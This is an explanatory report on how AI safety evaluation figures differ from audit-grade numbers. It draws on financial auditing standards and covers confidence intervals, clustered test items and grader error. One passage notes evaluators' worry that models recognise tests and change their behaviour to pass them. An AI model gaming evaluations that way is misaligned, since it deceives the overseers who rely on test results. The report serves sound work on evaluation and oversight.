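# Audit-Grade and Estimated Figures in AI Safety Evaluation Reports

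## What is the difference between an audit-grade figure and an estimate?

A safety evaluation is a test or study of an AI system's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards to assess its potential for harm. Developers run these evaluations during training and again before release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations instead examine people and procedures, such as how much a model helps a biologist plan an experiment or whether a company's safety protocols work. Developers fix the weaknesses they find and test again, until someone at the company decides whether to release the model.

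Most AI safety evaluations produce numbers, or phrases such as "low risk" that stand in for numbers. Outsiders see these results mainly in system cards and risk reports. A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe the model's tests and their results. It publishes risk reports periodically to argue how large the risks from all its models are, and often keeps a fuller version private. Both kinds of document contain some numbers that anyone with the logs could check and others that no amount of checking would make exact.

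### The kinds of figure and their readers

Nearly every kind of figure appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Benchmark scores come from a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. Rates of harmful answers come from sending the model requests it should decline. Anthropic reports the share of responses that did not help with the harm, which was 94.67% through the bare programming interface and 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, where standing instructions (a "system prompt") steer the model. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, compared with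 59% for its predecessor.

Studies with human participants give rougher numbers. Anthropic had experts develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model equal to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third chemist gave it 0. Staff surveys are even rougher. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its technical staff estimated, on average, that an earlier model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic itself estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than twofold, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, suspects that the staff's answers were too high.

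Some figures describe trends or forecasts. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one capability index and plots it over time to see whether progress is accelerating. Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98 on this index, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Anthropic also predicts that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on an internal test built from past engineering problems, but this can't be confirmed until such a model exists. Risk ratings are the furthest from audit-grade and have no unit. For example, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, as "low".

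These figures have different readers. Engineers want to find weaknesses while there is still time to fix them (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Executives need to decide whether to release a model. Boards are becoming a more formal audience. Six American companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set January dates for board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Regulators in California and the European Union are entitled to some of the same material, and the public gets launch posts and news stories.

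Different readers may receive different versions of a report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend full audit reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with summarised or redacted versions for everybody else. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry (ISED) similarly distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need every detail of a vulnerability to repair it. There are good reasons for this, since a full account of a jailbreak also shows readers how to carry it out, but it means that the largest group of readers also has the least context.

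### Two terms without a settled meaning

"Audit-grade" has no settled definition in AI, and the meaning of "audit" is not much more settled. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses the word for a formalised evaluation of a model. Brundage and colleagues use it for a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets a standard. A benchmark run could be an audit in the first sense, but in the second it would be one of the things an auditor examines. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what their reports include or leave out.

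In this report, an audit-grade figure is one with a stated definition and retained evidence, which a competent outsider could recompute or re-measure within a stated tolerance. A figure can be audit-grade before anyone has checked it, but the developer must have kept what a checker would need. The tolerance is needed because a language model often gives different replies to the same request, so an honest rerun will seldom reproduce a count exactly. The developer and the checker must therefore know beforehand how large a gap still counts as agreement.

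An estimate is a figure that depends on assumptions, sampling or judgement, so its true value is uncertain even when every record is correct.

The same number can be audit-grade in one claim and an estimate in another, so it makes sense to classify a number only together with the claim it supports. "The model answered 3% of the requests in this test" can be audit-grade. "The model answers 3% of harmful requests" is an estimate because it generalizes from a sample to requests that nobody sent.

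### Precision, accuracy and verifiability

Much of the confusion about these terms comes from running three properties together.

Precision is how little a result would change if someone repeated the test. ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval for its performance on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may not be better. Accuracy is how close a result is to the truth, and a precise result can be far from it. Suppose an AI grader counts refusals and tends to mistake evasive answers for them. Asking ten times as many questions would narrow the interval around the wrong number. Verifiability depends on whether someone else has enough detail about the prompts, model version, settings and scoring rule to repeat the work.

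Verifiable figures can therefore be wrong. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of one company's AI software, gives the example of a percentage saving calculated from two documented counts. Anyone can reproduce the arithmetic, but the saving still depends on whether the counts are accurate and what they mean. Conversely, an engineer who remembers that about one harmful request in thirty got through may be exactly right, even if no log survives to prove it.

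Anthropic reports two harmless-response rates, 94.67% (±0.73 percentage points) and 99.53% (±0.08 points). The ranges are far apart, but the rates don't contradict each other because one describes the bare model and the other describes the model with claude.ai's instructions. Neither includes the extra safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, that Anthropic applies in production. Anyone who quotes "the" harmless-response rate has chosen a configuration, perhaps without noticing, and readers can identify it only from the stated definition, not from the margin of error.

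### Four layers in one example

A hypothetical example helps show where checking stops working. To find out whether a safeguard against harmful requests is good enough, a developer sends the model 400 such requests, and the model answers 12 of them. The developer reports a rate of 3%, concludes that real users would succeed about that often, and declares the safeguard adequate. The count, the rate, the conclusion about real users and the judgment of adequacy are four different kinds of claim.

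| Layer | Claim in the example | Check that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The model answered 12 of 400 harmful requests | Inspect the logs |
| Measurement | The rate is 3% | Regrade the replies and recompute |
| Inference | Real users would succeed about that often | Test under other conditions, or compare with real use |
| Judgement | The safeguard is adequate | Have someone independent review the argument and the standard behind it |

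The logs can establish how many requests were sent, which version of the model received them, what it replied and how each reply was scored. But the developer usually keeps the logs, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". People can also be wrong about basic facts of their own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons were off for those chats over eleven months, until April 2026. Any argument from that period that assumed the filters covered all traffic relied on a false premise.

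At the measurement layer, the hard part of checking a rate such as 12 out of 400 is deciding whether 12 is the right count, which depends on what the grader treats as an answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name a drug dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively, so it marked many such replies as failures even where they discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would report a lower failure rate from the same transcripts. A checker therefore needs the written grading rule and the replies as well as the totals.

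Changes to the test itself matter as well. When Anthropic updated a virology question set to suit newer models, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, and it is probably right, but a reader who saw only one version would have ranked the two models with some confidence. (A sample of 400 leaves its own margin around the 3%, whose size follows from standard formulas.)

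At the inference layer, the old logs are of little further use because the claim is about conditions that nobody tested. If the 400 requests were single messages, they show little about how the model responds to a user who rephrases a refused request a hundred times. Kumari reports that Anthropic said in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. In the company's September system card, the bare model gave harmless responses to 99.30% of single-message requests about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of simulated conversations on the same subject, give or take 14 points. Nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first, although the tests use different material and grading, so the length of the conversation cannot be assumed to explain the whole gap.

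More testing helps here, up to a point. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. If they do, the test conditions contribute to the difference between measured behaviour and behaviour in real use.

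Whether 3% is adequate is a judgement. It might be fine for requests to write insulting verse but intolerable for requests about nerve agents. It depends on how bad a success would be, what other safeguards are in place, and how much risk the person deciding will accept. An outsider can still check a judgement by critiquing the argument for it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. The reviewers, who had access to some non-public material, did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. Their finding was about the argument, so the risk could still have been very low.

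Judgements can also change in ways that recalculation would not predict. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, even though it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Anthropic's earlier *Sabotage Risk Report* quotes the company's decision to write such reports to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective" assessments of what a model can do.

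An error in a lower layer affects every layer above it, but even perfect logs don't guarantee a sound inference or a sound judgement.

### How an estimate comes to pass for a fact

The layers matter more because readers usually see only the top one or two of the four. "The model answered 12 of our 400 single-message requests, by our grading rule" is awkward to put on a slide, so it becomes "3% of attacks succeed", and by the time it reaches the board it may be "the safeguard works". Nobody has lied, but a director who sees only the last version cannot tell that it rests on 400 messages. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces how scores become claims in several developers' published documents. Samadi's *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* adds that a technically serious evaluation can become weak public evidence once its wording hides the uncertainty.

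When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it published a test result separately from the caveat needed to interpret it. The new test measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The previous model, without its production safeguards, had done so 48% of the time, and Astra did so in "0% of cases". The sentence reporting this result gives neither the number of cases nor a margin of error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a revision made six days after publication, that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A customer who read only the launch post could easily conclude that Astra never goes beyond its authorised target.

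Retelling can also add claims. Anthropic wrote that it had no plans to release an internal model called Model 2. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, reports that the model is unreleased "due to increased concerns" over misalignment and cybersecurity. That may be true, but thezvi (2026) could only guess at the reason in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document. One guess was that Model 2 might simply be specialised for internal work.

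The change in the misalignment rating was also reported differently from how Anthropic explained it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) states in its headline that the risks themselves are rising, and attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic said those incidents had left it less sure. The difference matters to whoever has to act on the rating. A board that believes the danger has grown will ask for stronger safeguards, but it might first ask for better evidence if it knows that its staff have become less certain.

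## How do financial auditors treat figures that cannot be exact?

Many of the exact-looking figures in company accounts are estimates of amounts that nobody knows when the accounts come out. A bank has to estimate how much its customers won't repay, a carmaker how much its warranty repairs will cost, and a company in court how much it will have to pay if it loses. Auditors still give an opinion on the accounts, and they have detailed written rules for the figures they can't check exactly. People who call for audits of AI safety figures take the word "audit" from this practice, and often expect the same rigour.

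### Accounts for outsiders and accounts for managers

Most sizable companies produce two sets of accounts from the same books. One set, the financial statements, is for shareholders, lenders and regulators, who can't ask the finance department how it arrived at a number. They rely instead on fixed rules, which auditors call the financial reporting framework, and on an independent auditor who checks that the company followed them. The rules cover, for example, when a sale counts as revenue and how to value a building.

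Management accounts are for the people running the business. A retailer may want last week's sales by store on Monday morning, with estimates for the two stores that haven't reported yet. The company chooses the layout and definitions, mixes forecasts with results, and usually doesn't have the accounts audited. This is sensible because a manager who doubts a figure can ask whoever produced it, and an exact figure is useless if it arrives after the decision. But an internal figure can mislead outsiders who assume it was audited. Many safety test results start out as internal figures like these, and some later appear in a system card.

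Even rough internal figures draw on records that must be properly kept. US law requires listed companies to keep books that accurately reflect their transactions "in reasonable detail" and to maintain controls over how they record them. According to the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), guidance from the staff of the US securities regulator, this duty applies even when an error is too small to matter to investors.

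### How auditors test an estimate

The international standard for auditing estimates is ISA 540, which AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019) reproduces in full. Auditors of American listed companies instead follow *AS 2501* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets their rules and inspects their work. The steps are much the same in both standards.

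ISA 540 defines an accounting estimate as a monetary amount with estimation uncertainty, meaning "susceptibility to an inherent lack of precision in measurement". The auditor has to decide whether the estimate is reasonable under the accounting rules, not whether it is true. Under a PCAOB standard that has since been replaced, no single estimate "can be considered accurate with certainty".

Auditors also distinguish uncertainty from error. Whether a particular bakery will repay its loan is uncertain, however careful the bank's accountants are. But if a clerk enters the loan twice, the auditor treats that avoidable mistake as a misstatement. Safety evaluations contain both uncertainty and error. A test result is uncertain partly because it depends on which 400 requests happened to be included, whereas a wrongly scored reply is an error.

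Suppose a bank has lent $500 million to small businesses. It expects borrowers to default on 4% of that money and expects to lose half of the defaulted amount, so it sets aside a provision of $10 million (500 × 0.04 × 0.5). A larger provision would lower the bank's profit.

The auditor first compares the bank's past estimates with its actual losses. If last year's provision was $8 million and the losses came to $12 million, the auditor has some reason to doubt the bank's process, although the aim isn't to fault a past judgement that was sensible given the information available at the time.

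To test how the bank arrived at $10 million, the auditor examines the method, assumptions and data. The method is a multiplication. The auditor checks that it suits this sort of loan, that the accounting rules allow it and that the arithmetic is right, and wants a good reason for any change since last year. The assumptions are the 4% default rate and the one half. AS 2501 requires auditors to identify the significant assumptions, such as those that can't be based on observable data or those where a small change would greatly affect the estimate. For example, a default rate of 5% instead of 4% would add $2.5 million to the provision. The auditor also compares assumptions with each other, and would want an explanation if the bank assumed a mild year for its borrowers and a recession in its own budget. The data are the loan balances and payment histories, which the auditor can test by tracing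 a sample back to the signed agreements.

ISA 540 separates data from assumptions more strictly than everyday usage does. Data is what somebody can observe directly, obtain from outside the company or derive by a well-established technique, and everything else is an assumption. By that rule, the number of harmful requests a model answered would be data, while the belief that those requests resemble the ones real attackers will send would be an assumption.

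The auditor may also make an independent estimate, using a different model or the bank's own model with different inputs. If the evidence supports any default rate from 3.6% to 5.2%, the estimate is a range of $9 million to $13 million. The auditor can't widen this range just to be safe, because the evidence has to support both ends. The bank's $10 million falls inside the range, so there is no misstatement. If the bank had recorded $7 million, the misstatement would be $2 million, measured from the nearest end of the range rather than its middle.

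International and American auditing rules differ slightly when the evidence supports a single best figure. If that figure were $11 million, the $1 million gap between it and the bank's figure would count as a misstatement under ISA 540. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, which covers the evaluation of audit results, the gap ordinarily wouldn't count as one if the bank's figure was reasonable and followed the accounting rules.

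Accounts usually come out weeks or months after the date they describe, and the auditor can use events in between to check the figures. If a large borrower goes bankrupt in January after a year of missed payments, the bankruptcy is evidence of what the loan was worth on 31 December. A fire that destroys the borrower's factory in January provides very little evidence of the loan's value on that date.

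A figure within the range can still reflect bias. The bank chose $10 million from a range that ran up to $13 million, which makes its profit look higher. One such choice means little, but if the bank's estimates of legal costs, property values and pension liabilities also all favor higher profit, the auditor has to consider whether managers are manipulating the results. AS 2810 also covers estimates that cluster at the cautious end of their ranges one year and at the optimistic end the next, a pattern managers can use to smooth profits. A sign of bias isn't itself a misstatement, but a deliberate attempt to mislead is fraud. Safety reports may need this check for bias more than any of the others, because a developer makes dozens of choices about prompts, grading and exclusions, and each can be defensible even if together they skew the result in one direction.

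The auditor then checks what the bank tells readers about the uncertainty. The range in this example is $4 million wide, which could easily exceed the largest error the auditor would let pass in the accounts. ISA 540 allows for this, especially in banking and insurance, but the bank's disclosures then matter more. If the accounts give $10 million without mentioning the range, they could be materially misstated even though $10 million is a reasonable figure. OpenAI's "0% of cases" would be hard to approve at this step because it was published without a count or a margin of error.

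Auditors find estimates hard to audit. Estimates are often among the areas of greatest risk in an audit, according to the PCAOB's staff guide *Audit Focus*, partly because auditors may anchor on management's number and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. Inspectors also keep finding basic failures, such as auditors who hadn't identified the significant assumptions behind the estimate they were testing (CPA Practice Advisor, *PCAOB’s Latest ‘Audit Focus’ Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates*, 2025).

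### When an error is big enough to matter

Auditors ask whether an error is material rather than pursuing every one. Under American law, an error is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of information. A common rule of thumb is that an error below 5% of an item is not material. The SEC staff do not object to this rule as a first step, but they reject relying exclusively on any percentage.

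Their bulletin lists ways in which a small error can matter. It may turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' expectations, or help a manager qualify for a bonus. It may also determine whether the company has complied with a regulation or the terms of a loan. Suppose a lender can demand repayment if the borrower's annual profit falls below $10 million, and the borrower reports $10.1 million when the correct figure is $9.9 million. The error is only about 2%, but the correct figure would have entitled the lender to demand repayment.

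Safety evaluations have many thresholds near which a small error can matter. A scoring error of 0.02 could have moved Anthropic's virology score of 0.81 across the company's 0.80 threshold, while the same error in a score of 0.50 would have made no difference. A sensible tolerance for checking a safety figure therefore depends on how close the figure is to a threshold.

The kind of figure that contains the error also matters. A company that miscounts its cash has less excuse than one that misjudges a lawsuit, and the SEC staff advise particular care before offsetting an error in an estimate against an error in a figure the company could have measured precisely. A company also can't cancel one material error with another. If it materially overstates its revenue and overstates its costs by the same amount, the profit is right but the accounts are still misleading. Small errors are harder to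 excuse when they are deliberate, because managers who misstate a number on purpose presumably thought readers would care about it.

Under AS 2810, an auditor cannot assume that an error is a one-off. Similarly, someone checking a safety evaluation who finds one wrongly graded transcript would have reason to regrade more of them.

Factors other than size can also be misused to excuse large errors. In *Assessing Materiality*, Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, wrote that companies often cite context to argue that a numerically large error is immaterial. He warned that such a judgement isn't objective if it was influenced by a wish to avoid correcting published accounts.

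### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors can use a general standard called ISAE 3000 for subjects other than past financial results. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is one country's edition. Under the standard, an auditor gives either reasonable or limited assurance on a claim.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states a positive opinion. One model conclusion reads, "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The auditor then states the conclusion in negative form, reporting that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material breach of the law.

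A lay reader could easily miss the difference, and the negative sentence would be literally true of an auditor who had hardly looked. ISAE 3000 partly guards against that by requiring the auditor to do enough work to raise readers' confidence by a clearly more than trivial amount, and to investigate further after finding a sign of material error. The report on a limited engagement ordinarily describes the work in more detail than a reasonable-assurance report, because the conclusion means little to anyone who doesn't know what the auditor did.

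A subject that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance. If an auditor sets out to give reasonable assurance and can't find enough evidence, that is not an acceptable reason to switch to limited assurance.

At either level, the auditor first needs suitable criteria for measuring the claim. Among other things, the criteria must be free from bias, include anything that could affect readers' decisions, be clear enough for different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent results, and be available to readers. Vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify, so an auditor could not give assurance on a rating of "low" risk if nobody had written down what "low" meant. A company may write its own criteria, provided that the result isn't misleading. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale for AI companies, the AI Assurance Levels, but auditors using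 it would still need definite criteria.

### Checking the controls as well as the figures

Auditors of many large American listed companies give a separate opinion on internal control over financial reporting, the routines meant to prevent or catch errors. At the bank, one control might require a second manager to approve every change to the assumed default rate. Under AS 2810, the auditor bases this opinion on tests of the controls, errors in the accounts and any weaknesses already known.

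The two opinions can differ. If the bank arrived at a reasonable $10 million in a year when nobody reviewed the default rate, the auditor could accept the figure and still report a serious weakness.

An audit of AI safeguards would need the same separation, because a company can have a control without running it. Anthropic had biological-weapons filters, but they were off for its contractors' chats for eleven months. Testing a sample of the contractors' traffic could have revealed this gap, which a reviewer would have missed by only reading a description of the filters. Under ISAE 3000, however, a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period the auditor examined and gives no assurance that the process will keep working.

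### Sustainability reports as a precedent

Lawmakers have already tried to subject uncertain, non-financial figures to audit. The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires large companies to report on matters such as emissions and working conditions, including those in their supply chains, and to obtain limited assurance on what they report. Companies can seldom measure their suppliers' emissions themselves, so some of the figures are inevitably estimates.

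*Directive (EU) 2026/470*, which entered into force in March 2026, cut this scheme back by restricting the duty to companies with a turnover above €450 million and more than 1,000 employees on average. It also has a transitional exemption for 2025 and 2026 for companies that began reporting with the 2024 financial year and now fall outside the scope, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*.

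Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026) confirms that limited assurance remains mandatory for the companies still covered. At the end of 2026, these companies are paying for it even though the EU does not yet have a common standard for providing it. The European Commission's deadline for adopting one has moved from October 2026 to July 2027. According to the directive's preamble, the lack of harmonised standards has added to companies' problems. The EU had also planned to adopt standards for reasonable assurance if a study found them feasible, but it dropped that requirement to avoid raising companies' costs.

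The EU lets companies use estimates where they can't get information from their suppliers. Companies may also leave out trade secrets and classified information, subject to assurance, much as an AI developer might redact details of a jailbreak. The Commission plans to clarify which information counts as material, partly to reduce the risk that assurance providers encourage companies to report unnecessary information. Anyone designing audits of AI safety reports can expect similar arguments about cost, and would be wise to write the standard before making the audit compulsory.

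### Where the comparison breaks down

Financial auditors can check a company's figures against definitions that the company didn't write, which safety auditors mostly cannot do. AI developers largely write their own definitions of a harmful answer or a successful attack, and there is no shared framework for judging whether the resulting figures are reasonable.

Double-entry bookkeeping also helps financial auditors. A company records each transaction in at least two accounts, so if it invents a sale of $1 million, it also has to invent $1 million of cash or customer debt, which the auditor can check with the bank or the customer. An evaluation log usually has no matching record held by someone else, so if a developer deleted twenty embarrassing transcripts, there would be no mismatch to reveal it.

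Most accounting estimates can also eventually be checked against outcomes, such as whether borrowers repay their loans. A bank has thousands of loans, so random variation tends to average out. A catastrophe, by contrast, is a single event that has not happened. Suppose a developer estimates the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when the true figure is 1 in 100. The probability of ten years without one would be about 99% on the developer's estimate and about 90% on the true figure, so a decade without a catastrophe would hardly show that the estimate was ten times too low.

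The contrast is not absolute. ISA 540 acknowledges that some accounting estimates never have a directly observable outcome. Some safety figures do have one, since a developer that predicts how often attacks will succeed after release can later count the successes it detects. An industry can also write shared definitions.

A defender of the analogy can also reply that auditors check how a company made its estimates and have never vouched for their truth. ISAE 3000 includes a model opinion that a financial forecast is "properly prepared", which doesn't mean that the forecast will come true. In the same way, an auditor could report that a developer calculated its 3% from complete logs by a published grading rule, stated its assumptions and didn't settle every close call in its own favour. Such a report would be useful, and no one would need to know the real rate of successful attacks to write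 it.

This reply has a weakness, because checking how a figure was made is only as useful as the method is sound. Accounting rules exclude many bad methods before the auditor arrives. Where a developer picks its own method, the auditor may confirm only that staff carefully carried out a test of the wrong thing. ISAE 3000 gives the auditor grounds to refuse such work, since the auditor must judge whether the criteria are suitable before accepting it. It also allows assurance on only the part of a subject that has suitable criteria. For the developer that sent 400 harmful requests, the auditor could give assurance on the 12 answers and the 3% rate, but not on whether the safeguard is adequate. The auditor would still have to consider whether the developer had left out other tests with less favorable results.

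## How exact can the result of a safety evaluation be?

If a developer's model answers 12 of 400 harmful requests, 3% is only an estimate of its rate for harmful requests in general. Standard formulas give the size of some of the errors in that estimate, but other errors have no formula and can be larger.

### Chance in the choice of requests

Suppose the developer drew the 400 requests at random from a very large pool, and the grader made no mistakes. Another draw could easily have produced 9 or 16 answers. The standard error measures how much the rate tends to vary from draw to draw. Its formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of requests. Here the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97/400), or about 0.85 percentage points.

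The simplest 95% confidence interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 1.3% to 4.7%. This shortcut is unreliable when failures are rare. For a test with no failures at all it gives 0% to 0%, as if the developer had proved that the model never fails. Wilson's formula avoids the problem (z is the same 1.96):

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If the model answers 12 of 400 requests, the Wilson interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many requests, so 48 answers out of 1,600 would still give an interval of 2.3% to 4.0%.

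Comparisons between models are even less precise. If another model answered 20 requests in its own random sample of 400, its rate would be 5%, but the 2-point gap between the models would have a standard error of about 1.4 points and could well be due to chance.

The calculation is slightly different when an evaluation finds no failures. If a model fails 1% of the time, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate that can't be ruled out is 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. OpenAI's "0% of cases" for GPT-6 Astra would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10% if there were 30 cases, and of about 0.1% if there were 3,000.

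All of these calculations require the number of trials. Two Stanford researchers complained to Fortune that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of test items for an internal benchmark of hallucinations, which are falsehoods that a model presents as fact (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). Academic papers often omit statistical details too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, reports that only 16% of the papers in that review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

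### Requests that resemble each other

The Wilson interval assumes 400 independent requests. But a developer may have written 40 templates and made 10 variants of each by changing the wording or the name of a chemical. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the other nine, so the ten provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

Survey statisticians account for this with the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. A ρ of 0 means variants behave like unrelated requests, and a ρ of 1 means they always succeed or fail together. With 10 variants and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. Dividing 400 by 5.5 gives an effective sample of about 73, and the Wilson interval widens to roughly 1% to 10%.

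Writing more variants would hardly help. With 100 variants of each template, the developer would have 4,000 requests, but the effective sample would only rise from 73 to 79, and it could never exceed 80 however many variants were added. Using 400 separate templates with one request each would bring the effective sample back to 400.

In this example the standard error grows by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3, which is large but plausible. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated tests with different degrees of clustering, and the correct standard errors averaged about 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, cites earlier work in which the ratio could exceed 3.

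Forty templates is also a small number for estimating the correlation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, below which the standard corrections tend to understate the uncertainty. To check the interval, an outsider needs to know which requests came from which template, which a file of 400 separate results won't show.

### Mistakes by the grader

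Developers often have another language model grade the replies. That grader can flag a harmless reply or miss a harmful one. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes, and its false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. If these are known, a correction first developed for screening tests recovers the true failure rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in this form:

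true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With a grader that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, a model that never gave a harmful answer would score 2%. A measured harmful-reply rate of 3% corrects to (0.03 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%, which is 4 or 5 of the 400 replies. The grader flagged about 4 of these, along with about 8 of the 395 or so harmless replies. Most of its flags were wrong, even though it judged 98% of the harmless replies correctly, because there were so many harmless replies.

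The corrected rate is sensitive to the grader's specificity. It would be zero if the specificity were 97%, and 2.2% if it were 99%. The developer therefore needs people to grade a sample of replies to measure the grader's accuracy, and that sample has its own margin of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) provides an interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. Suppose people graded 50 harmful and 200 harmless replies and found the grader to be 90% and 98% accurate on them, respectively. The interval for the true rate is then 0% to about 4.3%, and the 200 harmless replies contribute more to its width than the 400 test requests do. Sending the model more requests can't remove the uncertainty from those replies. If the requests also come from 40 templates, using the effective sample size of 73 in the same formula raises the upper end of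 the interval to almost 10%.

Several recent papers compared a grader's labels with human labels. *SARSteer* (2025) did so for a safeguard on models that take audio input, and *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) for AI agents with and without long-term memory. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which isn't about safety, the grader classified pairs of points from two peer reviewers as similar or not. "Positive" in the table means a harmful reply in the first three rows and a similar pair in the last.

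| Grader | Positives it caught | Negatives it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 183 of 186 (98%) | 43 of 314 (14%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, no memory | 79 of 83 (95%) | 35 of 772 (5%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 175 of 177 (99%) | 112 of 678 (17%) |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | 61 of 70 (87%) | 3 of 94 (3%) |

Even the lowest of these false-alarm rates, 3 in 94, would produce about 13 flags on 400 harmless replies, more than the 12 in the example. All 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* were replies that opened with a clear refusal and then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate. Graders can also miss unsafe replies. A simple text-matching grader in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) missed most of them, labelling under 1% of replies unsafe.

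Automated graders do worst when someone is trying to defeat the model's safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 replies from such tests, all of which an automated grader had flagged as harmful. People judged 5,205 of them, or 78%, to be harmless. Four other graders did only slightly better than chance on average, and they sometimes agreed almost unanimously with one another while disagreeing with the human labels. Because people saw only flagged replies, the study can't show how many harmful ones the first grader missed. Graders are also better at spotting explicit content such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

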